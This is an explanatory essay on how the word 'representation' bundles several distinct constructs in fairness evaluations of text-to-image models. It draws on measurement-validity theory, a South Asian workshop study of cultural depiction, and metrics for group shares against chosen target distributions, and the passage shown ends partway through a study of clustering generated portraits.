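# "Representation" as a suitcase word in AI fairness evaluation

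## What the words mean: representation, suitcase words and unobservable constructs

Fairness evaluations of AI systems often report how well a system "represents" people, groups or cultures. Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from a written prompt, are a common subject of such evaluations. Suppose someone gives one of these models the prompt "a wedding in Lahore" and gets back twenty pictures, with brides, grooms, guests, food and a hall or courtyard behind them. Is this good representation? The person who asks could have any of these questions in mind:

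- Do different kinds of people turn up in the right proportions? And what makes a proportion right: the population of Lahore, the guests at real weddings, or some idea of fairness?
- Are the details correct? Do people there wear that garment, in that way, at a wedding?
- Is anything missing that a guest from Lahore would look for?
- Is this Lahore at all, or a generic South Asian wedding that could as well be in Delhi?
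- Do the things in the picture belong together?
- What do the pictures suggest about the people in them? Twenty weddings in crumbling courtyards might each be accurate and together imply that everyone in the city is poor.

A set of images can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Twenty pictures of one wealthy family could get every garment right but leave out most of the city, while pictures of a well-balanced set of guests could get all the clothes wrong. Anyone who reports a single score for "representation" has therefore either answered one of these questions without saying which or combined the answers to several. Several of the distinctions come from workshops in which South Asian participants judged AI images of their own cultures. The general complaint that one familiar word can hide several different things is much older.

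### Suitcase words

In *Consciousness is a Big Suitcase*, a talk published by the website Edge, the AI pioneer Minsky (1998) argued that most words for the mind, such as "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", are jumbles of different ideas. He called them suitcase words. He worried that once a jumble has one name, people take it for one thing, see no parts in it to study, and conclude that it is a mystery. He guessed that consciousness contains 40 or 50 different mechanisms, and said people use the word "memory" to avoid describing perhaps dozens of phenomena. He also suggested that the processes inside "consciousness" may share a name because many of them keep track of what a person has just been doing.

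Twenty years later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) took up the term in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a critique of how machine-learning researchers write. (They credit it to Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*.) One of their examples is "generalization", which in its technical sense means that a model does well on test data after learning from training data. More loosely, the word can mean that a model will work on a different population or outside the laboratory. A reader who confuses the two senses will overestimate the model. Another example is "interpretability", where two papers can seem to discuss the same thing while using the word for different concepts. Lipton and Steinhardt object to suitcase words in technical arguments, such as an equation that treats "intelligence" as a single number, but they accept them in other uses, such as "artificial intelligence"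 as the name of a university department. The same objection applies to a benchmark score for "representation".

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, applied the idea of a suitcase word to "representativeness", a close relative of "representation". They argue that representativeness is basically the ability of one thing to stand for another, such as a sample for a population or an instance for a category. But people use the word to mean that something is typical or characteristic, that a sample matches a population proportionately, or more generally that something is accurate, generalizable, inclusive or broad in its coverage.

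The same twenty pictures can't always satisfy all of these meanings. If a community makes up one percent of a city, a proportionate set would contain, on average, a fifth of a picture of them, so most such sets would leave them out. Coverage, however, requires at least one picture. If the aim is to show what is typical, leaving them out might count as a success. Chasalow and Levy found the same conflict in how researchers describe datasets. Some call a dataset representative when its groups match their shares of the population, and others when every group has an equal number of examples. A dataset can meet both definitions only if the groups are the same size in the population.

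Another problem with the "typical" sense is that a choice of what is typical can reflect an ideal. Chasalow and Levy's example is *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, that Helen and Robert Lynd published in 1929. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Much of the public still took the book as a portrait of the country.

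### From a representative sample to a representative method

Statisticians have been arguing over the word since the 1890s. At that time they trusted complete counts, but the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer had been running sample surveys for years, and in 1895 he argued for them at a meeting of the International Statistical Institute in Berne. According to *The First Controversy*, a history on Statistics Canada's website, he said that part of a population could yield useful information if the statistician chose it carefully enough to reflect the whole in miniature. Some colleagues thought this was dangerous because they believed no calculation could replace the observation of facts.

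A miniature of the population is reliable only for the features that somebody has checked. In one of Kiaer's surveys, enumerators had instructions to visit well-to-do and poor homes as well as typical middle-class ones. For men in the towns, the share in each occupation was within about a percentage point of the census. Yet 60 percent of the men in the sample were married, against 53 percent in the census, perhaps because young bachelors were harder to find at home. Chasalow and Levy call the hope of a match on every variable at once "universal representativeness", and point out that such a match is impossible. The variables are endless, and their combinations would have to match too.

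By the 1920s the dispute had moved on to how to choose a sample. Random selection gives every unit the same chance of inclusion, without using anyone's judgment. In purposive selection, the statistician picks groups of units that seem likely to resemble the whole. A 1926 report to the International Statistical Institute endorsed both methods. Soon afterwards two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had to decide which returns from the 1921 census to save from destruction. They used purposive selection and kept the returns from 29 of Italy's 214 districts.

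Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used their work as a test case to examine the assumptions behind purposive selection. He treated the whole problem as one of estimation, in which the statistician infers a population's characteristics from a sample with a known risk of error. He proposed what he called confidence intervals, ranges that miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review of the field, he also showed that stratified random sampling, which divides the population into groups and draws at random within each, was preferable to the balanced samples of the day.

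Neyman shifted the word "representative" from the sample to the sampling method. He conceded that a "generally representative sample" was hard to define but thought, in a passage that Chasalow and Levy quote, that one could define a representative method of sampling. As a result, researchers can oversample a small group, weight its answers down afterwards, and still have a survey that is representative in Neyman's sense, even though the sample does not resemble the population.

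This answer suits a survey, because a survey has a population to describe. For image generation, it solves only half the problem. With enough randomly drawn images, an evaluator can estimate how often a model shows, say, elderly wedding guests, and how uncertain the estimate is. But sampling cannot determine the target distribution (the group shares that an evaluation treats as correct or fair), so that has to be decided separately.

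### Representative test data and representation in outputs

Much of the writing on representation in AI is about datasets. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) asked what makes the data for testing a system representative, and reduced this to two questions: representative of what, and of whom? In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer wants to release a model for reading street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. If every test image shows an American sign, a high score is very weak evidence that the model can read British ones.

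Their other case is a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese text from the web would come mostly from Brazil, so testing on it would be a poor measure of how the detector works in Angola or Mozambique. The test could also miss words whose meaning differs between countries, such as *bicha*, which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. The amount of text from each country shouldn't simply follow its number of speakers either. Bergman and colleagues argue that if Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, although far fewer people live there. Developers seldom choose test data this deliberately. In 32 papers from the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the team found that an eighth made claims about representation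 and a quarter about diversity, while three papers explicitly considered groups when building a dataset.

All this concerns what goes into a test. In image generation the fairness question is usually about what comes out: how people, groups or cultures appear in the pictures. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the vocabulary crosses over. Chasalow and Levy report "representation bias" as a fault of data, such as a disproportionate sample. For Bergman and colleagues "representational biases" arise when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A carefully representative set of test prompts may be exactly what exposes bad representation in the images. (The "internal representations" of machine learning, the patterns that a model learns from its training data, are a different matter altogether and have no bearing on this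 one.)

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Representation, in the sense of how people appear, cannot be measured directly. Social scientists have long studied such qualities, which they call constructs, by inferring them from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach to the study of fairness in computing. In one of their examples, a researcher uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which works tolerably well for a chief executive and a barista but fails for an artist with a fortune and no salary. Turning a construct into a concrete measuring procedure is called operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach criticise computer scientists for tending to confuse the construct with its measure, so that they treat income as status and overlook cases like the artist's.

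A framework from political science is useful for the steps in between. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels, from top to bottom. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition that a particular researcher adopts. The indicators are the procedures for scoring, and the scores are the results. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to the evaluation of generative AI and renames the lower two levels "measurement instruments" and "measurements". Its worked example is measuring how much of the text that a language model produces demeans social groups.

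The background concept here covers every social group and every notion of what it means to demean one. To systematise it, the researchers first choose some groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define demeaning text, for instance as text with dehumanising or offensive associations. This still leaves too much open to interpretation, so they list specific patterns that a reader can find in the text: sentences that equate the group with an animal, an object or a disease. The score for one output is c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K, where K is the number of patterns and each c is the count of one pattern in that output. The total for a set of outputs is the sum of their scores.

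Even adding the counts is a decision about meaning, because it treats one comparison with vermin as exactly as bad as one comparison with furniture. Someone might reasonably object to that before any text is scored.

Next, the researchers develop the instrument, which includes choosing annotators to do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how such remarks come across, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and pilot rounds to bring out disagreements. The researchers obtain measurements only after this preparation.

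Keeping the levels apart lets people tell whether they disagree about the definition or about how the annotators applied it. People with no technical training can join the first kind of disagreement. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from high-level definitions of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers for the rest. The definitions don't specify whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype, so each worker has to decide, and they may decide differently. An evaluator who asks people to rate the Lahore pictures from one to five for "cultural representation" makes the same jump.

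Adcock and Collier take a sensible middle position on how freely researchers can choose a definition. A field's existing usage limits the plausible options, and a researcher who goes beyond them will be misunderstood. Within those limits, they see little use in claims about what a concept "really" means, and ask researchers to justify a definition by the purpose of the research. On that view, an evaluator who counts group shares and one who checks garments may both have legitimate definitions of representation, provided each states and defends theirs for the purpose at hand.

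### Kinds of validity

Adcock and Collier define measurement as valid when the scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept. They found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity", and recommended treating the various validation procedures as different kinds of evidence for validity as a single concept. Jacobs and Wallach use seven kinds, and stress that validity is a matter of degree. Five of the seven matter most for images, and the demeaning-text example illustrates all of them.

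Content validity is the extent to which a measure captures all the relevant parts of the concept and nothing else. The list of patterns above omits common slurs, which is an obvious gap. People with disabilities might also add being called "inspirational", which an outsider could easily miss.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. The researchers could test this by comparing their annotators' counts with those of a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) trained to find the same patterns. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound, since two measures with the same flaw will also agree.

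Discriminant validity requires that measures of different things not track each other too closely. Demeaning text is often hostile, so a measure of it should correlate somewhat with a measure of hostility. If the two gave nearly identical results, though, the researchers would have reason to suspect that they had built a hostility detector. This may be the most important of the five for a suitcase word. Splitting "representation" into accuracy, coherence and the rest is easy on paper, but it achieves little if the separate scores always rise and fall together, perhaps because raters are marking an overall impression.

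Scores have predictive validity if they predict something outside the measure that should be related to them. Text that demeans a group often appears when the user's prompt mentioned that group, so the scores should help predict which prompts mentioned it. Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the scores. If a company suppresses every output with a high count, it may also block outputs that would help a disabled user write about being demeaned.

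Failures of validity can harm people, as a case from American health care shows. Some health-care systems use models to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care. Many of these models use a patient's future costs to measure need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs. Jacobs and Wallach retell an investigation by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. Given the large racial disparities in health, one would expect, if anything, the opposite pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. So the measure failed on content, on discriminant and predictive validity, and in its consequences. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs might not have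 revealed any of these failures.

But validity checks are of limited use when people disagree about the concept itself. Jacobs and Wallach's main case is COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend. Other researchers then proved that no such system can equalise both measures when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Each side had measured a real property of the system and called it fairness. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this was a dispute about values expressed in mathematical terms, and they want such disputes held openly so that the people affected can take part. Disagreements over whether images should mirror a population or correct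 its inequalities look very similar.

### How evaluators test a text-to-image model

Evaluators write or collect a set of prompts and have the model generate several images for each, because the same prompt gives a different picture every time. The images can then be scored in four ways. People can label what they see, rate it on a scale or choose the better of two pictures. Classifiers can detect objects or guess the apparent gender, age or skin tone of a face, although Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring traits such as race or gender from observable properties is likely to cause harm even when the evaluators mean well. An alignment metric such as CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt by turning each into a list of numbers and calculating how close the two lists are. A model judge, which is a multimodal language model given the image and a question about it, can replace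 human raters. The evaluators then combine the scores, usually by averaging over images and prompts. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, all four ways of scoring are instruments, and choosing one doesn't settle which meaning of representation the evaluators have in mind. Model judges also need validating, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models as judges using the same kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach set out.

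## The study behind the argument: how South Asian participants judged AI images of their cultures

The argument that the word "representation" covers several qualities rests largely, at least for AI images of cultures, on one study by four Google researchers. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge AI images of their own cultures, and recorded how they judged them. The researchers took the phrase "suitcase word" from Chasalow and Levy.

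Qadri and colleagues were unhappy with how others evaluated cultural representation. Some researchers compared generated images statistically with reference images, some counted how often a model produced stereotypical pictures of a nationality, and some had anonymous crowdworkers rate images on narrow scales. These researchers often left "representation" undefined, and they chose the categories themselves. Skin tone, for example, is a common measure of diversity, but it may not distinguish social groups in a given country. Qadri and colleagues wanted to know which categories people would use if nobody supplied any.

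### How the study worked

The team recruited participants through university researchers in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and a research manager in India. These local partners also advised on which social divisions mattered in each country, since Hindus, for instance, are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. The team selected 15 people per country, of whom 11 took part in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and all 15 in India. Participants varied a good deal in region and language, and included speakers of Balti, Burushaski, Sylheti and Kashmiri. They varied less in age and schooling. Thirty of the 37 were under 35, and all but six had at least an undergraduate education.

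Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the images and sent each participant their own set, and the participants commented on whether each image was a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. This is a sensible way to find out what people mean by the word, but it would be a mistake as a way of scoring a model, because it would jump from a vague concept to a rating, which Wallach and colleagues criticise.

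Participants then attended workshops of about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online for two groups in India. They discussed what they wanted from images of their culture, refined their prompts to try to get better images from a generative model, and discussed the results. Participants had already judged their own images alone, so the researchers also had a record of what each person thought before hearing from the others.

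The team analysed the transcripts and comments using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages with short codes, group the codes into larger themes, and debate the grouping until they agree. This method openly depends on the researchers' interpretation. It also produced criteria with examples but no frequencies, so readers can't tell how many of the 37 participants cared about a given criterion or how often the images failed to meet it.

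### Five things the participants looked for

Qadri and colleagues sorted the participants' judgments into five dimensions. The simplest is incorrectness, which means that a depicted thing doesn't match its real counterpart. Sri Lankan participants, for example, could not generate a correct image of the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in their country. Because there is only one Lotus Tower, anyone can check an image of it against a photograph.

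Missingness is the absence of things that members of a culture expect to see. One Sri Lankan participant saw no post offices, railway stations or local food in any of the pictures, and no beaches, although the country is an island. Another saw no Naa tree, Bo tree or national bird. No single picture has to contain a beach, so the complaint makes sense only for a set of images.

Specificity is whether a depiction fits a particular subculture and not just a broader or neighbouring one. A participant from Assam, in India's north-east, who was shown women in saris said the saris were from another region, which she called "mainstream India". A Pakistani participant thought the long dresses and hijabs in one image were more Arab than Pakistani. In both cases the clothes were real but came from another region or culture.

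Coherence means that the elements of an image belong together. One participant described people in Tamil dress with lanterns that looked Chinese, and nothing to indicate the Sinhalese new year. Another was puzzled by a family in which the mother looked European and the boy seemed to be wearing a sari, and gave the picture two out of five. People could also clash with their setting. A Pakistani participant objected to women in jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and these women looked ready for a picnic. An Indian participant objected to people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. She also said that covered heads belonged to her mother and grandmother's Punjab, and that she no longer saw them even in villages.

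The last dimension is connotation, what an image suggests beyond what it literally shows. In one set of pictures, every Pakistani man had a beard. A participant pointed out that many Pakistani men don't, including one in the room, and that his own was very short. Each picture could be accurate on its own, but the worry was that the set as a whole repeated a Western stereotype. The same participant complained that there were no women in the pictures, and said he didn't know "what they think of us".

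According to Qadri and colleagues, people needed more local knowledge as their judgements moved from incorrectness towards connotation. Checking whether an image shows a tower correctly is close to pattern recognition, but someone has to know a society fairly well to say which lakes people go boating on. Sometimes participants couldn't explain their objection and said only that a picture had a "vibe" or an "energy".

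The dimensions overlap somewhat. The complaint about absent women appears under connotation, but it could just as well be an example of missingness. Chinese lanterns at a Sri Lankan festival are incoherent, and they also belong to the wrong culture, which sounds like a failure of specificity. "Everyone has beards" is, on its face, a statement about proportions. The list has no dimension for each group's share of the images, even though many fairness evaluations measure little else. The participants did talk about shares, but mostly when discussing what they wanted from the images.

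### Thin and thick

The "thick" in the title comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both. A third boy might parody the wink to amuse his friends, and practise the parody at home in front of a mirror. The boy who winked might even have been faking, to make outsiders suspect a conspiracy that didn't exist. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the example famous in his 1973 essay *Thick Description*.

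A thin description of the boy at the mirror is that he is contracting his right eyelids, while a thick description is that he is rehearsing a parody of a friend who faked a wink to fool people. An observer can give the thick description only if they know the social code that turns a closed eye into a signal. Geertz saw working out such layers of meaning as an anthropologist's job.

Qadri and colleagues carry this over to evaluation. A thin evaluation scores observable details against a reference. In a thick evaluation, people who know the culture interpret what the details mean, preferably in discussion with each other. Faced with the bearded men, a thin evaluation might confirm that these are men with well-drawn beards in a plausible Pakistani street. A thick one would also pick up what it suggests about a country when all its men look like that. (Moral philosophers use "thick" in another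 sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams adapted the word from Geertz and applied it to ethical concepts that depend on facts, such as courage and treachery.)

The comparison with the wink is imperfect. The boy either meant something by closing his eye or he didn't, so an observer who sees a wink can be mistaken. But probably nobody meant anything by the beards. Their meaning comes from viewers and the pictures of Pakistan they have seen before, and different viewers may see different things in them. This makes thick evaluation of images harder than Ryle's example suggests, because there may be no intention to identify.

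Qadri and colleagues object to using thin methods for everything, but they don't want to abolish them. They quote the anthropologist John Jackson, who considers thin description a necessary starting point that is "not nearly enough all by itself".

### The argument and its two versions

Qadri and colleagues don't set their argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. People who judge images of their own culture use several criteria, of which factual accuracy is only one.
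2. These criteria correspond to different constructs.
3. A method of measurement has to suit the construct it is supposed to measure.
4. Evaluators mostly use methods that suit the accuracy of physical things.
5. So these methods cannot measure cultural representation by themselves. The other constructs need other methods, and researchers should develop those together with the people depicted.

The workshops directly support the first premise. The third is the ordinary requirement of validity, and the fourth is a fair but broad description of the field. The second premise is the difficult one, and Qadri and colleagues word it two ways within a few lines.

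In one version of the argument, "representation" contains several constructs, each of which needs its own approach to measurement. In the other, evaluators confuse just two, a thin construct (accuracy about the physical world) and a thick one (such as coherence, meaning whether the social world in the picture is consistent and plausible). An evaluator who accepts the first version should report about five scores, and needs evidence that coherence and connotation differ from each other. If there are only two constructs, coherence and connotation could be aspects of a single social quality, and two scores might be enough. At another point, Qadri and colleagues write as if the dimensions become gradually thicker from incorrectness to connotation, which suggests a scale with no clear dividing line.

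The two-construct version, which sorts the dimensions into physical and social ones, fits the study's own examples rather badly, because most of the judgments in them combine something visible with a social standard. Software could check whether a beach appears in a picture, but whether pictures of Sri Lanka ought to include beaches is a social question. Anyone can see the border of a sari, but it takes local knowledge to say that the woman pictured wouldn't wear it. Even the Lotus Tower had a social side for the participants, some of whom connected a model's failure to draw their landmarks with the unequal relations between the global North and South.

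### Does the conclusion follow?

The examples show that the criteria differ in meaning, which takes only one clear case. If every beard in a set of images is accurate and the set still implies something false about Pakistanis, then accuracy and connotation can't be the same thing.

To establish discriminant validity, meaning that the five dimensions are separate constructs for the purpose of measurement, researchers would need scores for the same images on all five. Qadri and colleagues did not collect such scores, and doing so was not the aim of their study. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) has since made a small start, with ratings of coherence, stereotyping and demeaning content that were not strongly correlated.

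Qadri and colleagues plausibly treat the remarks about a "vibe" as evidence that some cultural knowledge will not fit into a rubric. But someone who feels that a picture is wrong and can't say why is judging it as a whole. If many judgments are like that, raters may find it hard to score coherence and connotation separately, even if the two are defined differently.

It is also unclear why there should be five dimensions. Thematic analysis gives researchers a lot of freedom in choosing categories, and other teams have chosen different ones. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of analysis on what 24 participants in India said about AI-written stories and arrived at seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplification, factual errors, linguistic inaccuracies and logical errors. Qadri and colleagues' "incorrectness" would probably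 fall under two of these. Missingness has no category of its own, perhaps because the participants worked largely by highlighting passages, and they couldn't highlight what a story left out.

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, showed pictures of single objects to 27 people from three groups: residents of Kerala and of Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India, and blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom. Two concerns came up in all three groups. One was recognisability, which is close to specificity. For example, a guide cane should not look like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. The other was whether the object would work. A *mridangam*, a South Indian drum, needs its leather straps because the player tunes it with them. This second concern has no obvious place among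 the five dimensions, though it may be more likely to come up when people look at a drum than at a street.

Some of the five also appear far from South Asia. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities judge illustrated AI stories about living with diabetes, and identified eight ways the stories went wrong. One of these, omission, is much like missingness. Substitution, where something from another community replaces the right thing, resembles a failure of specificity. For example, *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about three non-Zimbabwean communities. Stereotyping is also among the eight. Other problems depend on the medium, such as contradictions between text and image, or Portuguese that sounded Brazilian to readers in Mozambique.

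These studies make it very likely that people in many places judge cultural depictions by more than accuracy, and that they notice absences, stereotypes and elements borrowed from neighbouring cultures. They give little reason to think that five is the right number of categories. The design of the South Asian study probably influenced its list, because participants had to put a landmark or an event into their prompts, which almost guaranteed that they would have landmarks to check. Qadri and colleagues hope that their categories will transfer to other places, but they don't claim this and leave it to later research to find out.

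The researchers suggest that thin evaluation may be enough for incorrectness, while other dimensions need thick evaluation. They call this a hypothesis that still needs to be validated. They did not run a thin evaluation on the same images to see what it would miss.

Johnson and colleagues later tried a mixture of the two. They asked participants which pictures of an object they would show to the public and why, and turned the answers into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. An image passed only if it met every one. When a researcher applied the lists by hand, the results matched the majority's verdict for more than 80 percent of the images, but this test favored the lists because the same verdicts had been used to make them. The team then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, apply the lists to 300 new images. It agreed with the human labels 78 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the object,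 but was usually too lenient. For example, it passed 17 percent of the pictures of Kerala's snake boats, although the human annotator had passed none.

So a thick discussion can produce a thin checklist that works tolerably well for single objects. But to make the checklist, the team left out any criterion that the participants strongly disagreed on, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. The participants had disagreed on a third of the images.

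### What the participants disagreed about

Some of the most interesting parts of the South Asian workshops were disagreements. In Pakistan, one participant asked the group whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins", take out the electricity poles and make the city very clean. He decided that he wouldn't always want that, because it would not be accurate. Another said that officials and ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan, but that she and the others wanted the poles and the stray cats. A third thought that too much insistence on realism would restrict what AI could do artistically.

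The same group argued about clothes. Some participants worried that pictures of women in traditional dress would make Pakistan look backward. One woman answered that the images should show the culture and not a small minority of women. She said a crop top was "very me", but she wouldn't expect to see one in the bazaar. A man replied that surely one picture in four could show a modern woman. They both knew that Pakistani women wear traditional and modern clothes, so more accurate images would not settle their disagreement. She wanted the pictures to show what is typical and he wanted them to cover the range, which are two of the meanings that Chasalow and Levy found in "representative".

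Qadri and colleagues distinguish disputes of this kind from gaps in knowledge, which discussion can fill. Participants in Pakistan discovered, for example, that they had very different ideas of the festival of Nauroz. In Skardu, in the north, people hold egg contests and celebrate for ten days. Another northerner knew it for music and sports. A participant from Punjab had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. An evaluator who recruited "Pakistanis" to judge pictures of Nauroz could easily recruit people who know nothing about it.

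Discussion also changes minds. Qadri and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and one Sri Lankan participant thought everyone would have a keener eye the next time. But it complicates measurement, because a group's verdict may depend on who was in the room and who spoke up. Averaging private ratings, however, would hide the reasons for a disagreement and might produce a score that matches nobody's view. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from the humanities, arguing that several readings of a cultural work can be valid at once, so evaluators shouldn't expect answers to converge.

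The participants had no common standard for diversity either. A woman from Kashmir said that what counts as diversity in the "First World" might be "monotony in my area". She understood why developers elsewhere try to include Muslims, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. When she asked for a Kashmiri woman, she wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim, as well as women in hijabs. An evaluator who counted hijabs as a sign of diversity would have given a high score to the pictures she found monotonous.

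## Representation as the share of each group

Counting people is still the most common way to measure representation in generated images. An evaluator gives a model prompts that mention a person without specifying what kind, and generates many images. The evaluator then labels the people in them by perceived gender, skin tone or age, and compares each group's share with a target distribution. The choices made at each step can change the result.

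*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each model and ran all 3,200 through DeepFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a face. DeepFace classified 93.7 percent of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6 percent of those in GPT Image's as men. Across both models, it classified more than 96 percent of the people as white.

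If Balestri had reported only the pooled share of women, 61.5 percent, both models would have looked fairly balanced. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT Image drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being", but women 72.5 percent of the time for "someone". *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) had already reported this effect in Stable Diffusion, an older open model. Human labelers classified 55 percent of its faces as women's when the prompt ended in "a person", and 23 percent when it ended in "one person". A model's share of women can therefore vary even between prompts that mean the same thing, and a benchmark score is an average over the prompts chosen for it.

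### Turning shares into a score

Suppose a model produces 100 images of nurses and 80 of them show women. Write p for a group's share of the images, q for its share in the target distribution, and K for the number of groups. There are several ways to sum up the result:

- Parity difference = p(women) − p(men) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.
- Total variation distance = ½ Σ |p − q|, where the sum runs over the groups. If the target is an even split, this is ½ (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.50|) = 0.30.
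- Normalised entropy = −(Σ p log p) / log K = 0.72. It is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups have equal shares.

Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret, because it is the fraction of images that would have to switch groups to reach the target. Here that is 30 out of 100. It also works with any number of groups and any target. Entropy doesn't use a target, and it is always highest at an even split. It is also the same whichever group is in the majority, so 80 men and 20 women would also score 0.72.

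The same hundred images score 0.60, 0.30 or 0.72 depending on the formula, and a higher score is better for the entropy measure but worse for the other two. Readers need to know which formula each evaluation used before they can compare scores.

### Choosing the target

The distance of 0.30 is measured from a target in which half the nurses are women. An alternative target is the share of women in the real workforce. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which women held, on average, 86.8 percent of the jobs in the fifth of professions with the most women. Nursing very likely belongs in that fifth, so 86.8 percent can serve as a rough stand-in for the share of women among American nurses.

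| Women in 100 images of nurses | Distance from an even split | Distance from a workforce share of 86.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The model with 80 women shows far too many by the first target and slightly too few by the second. The last row shows that if the workforce is the target, a model that never draws a male nurse does better than one that draws men and women equally often. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, a summary of research from 2023, reports a real example, in which every nurse that Stable Diffusion drew was a woman.

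The argument for the workforce target is that pictures inform people, and an even split would give a false impression of who nurses are. The argument against it is that the workforce partly reflects who was encouraged to become a nurse, and pictures may reinforce that pattern. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) cite research on image search in which the mix of people shown for an occupation affected participants' stated interest in it and whether they expected to be valued there. An evaluator must also choose whose workforce to use, since American statistics are an odd standard for a user in Lahore. Microsoft's researchers compared models with image search results as well as labour statistics. The comparison with search results in effect tests whether a model is worse than what people already see.

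Official statistics can show what share of nurses are women in a given country and year. Whether pictures of nurses should match that share depends on what the pictures are for and on how much weight someone gives to accuracy, encouragement or equal visibility.

An even split depends on how the evaluator draws the categories, though it may look neutral. The Monk scale, a common measure of skin tone, has ten steps from light to dark. In *Imagen 3* (2024), a paper on one of its image models, Google sorted these steps into four bands, while other evaluators use five. In both schemes the darkest band is steps 9 and 10. Equal shares would put a quarter of all people in that band if there are four bands, and a fifth if there are five. Google also divided people into under and over 30, and an even split between those groups would make half of all people under 30.

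Some researchers now state a target distribution before generating images. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) declares one, draws prompts for subgroups in those proportions, and measures how closely the skin tones in the images match it. Declaring the target opens the value judgment to debate, although a model can match a bad target perfectly. Without a declared target, it is hard to say when a model has overcorrected. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that prompts meant to increase diversity worked well on Google's Imagen 4 and had little effect on DALL-E 3, while Grok-2 Image often "overcorrected into uniform outputs". The researchers also warn that such prompts can produce unrealistic distributions, which is a flaw only if the goal includes realism.

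### Labelling people who don't exist

A person in a generated image has no gender or ethnicity to check a label against, so Luccioni and colleagues tried to measure diversity without assigning identities to anyone.

The researchers first used three systems, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, to generate portraits of people at work, with 68 combinations of words for gender and ethnicity in the prompts. They used a vision-language model to convert the 2,040 images into lists of numbers, then grouped similar lists into 24 clusters. They could look up which prompts had produced the images in each cluster, though the clusters themselves had no identity labels. For example, one cluster tended to contain images from prompts for white men. The researchers then generated portraits for 146 professions without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and checked which cluster each portrait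 most resembled. For 40 percent of these portraits, it was the cluster associated with white men.

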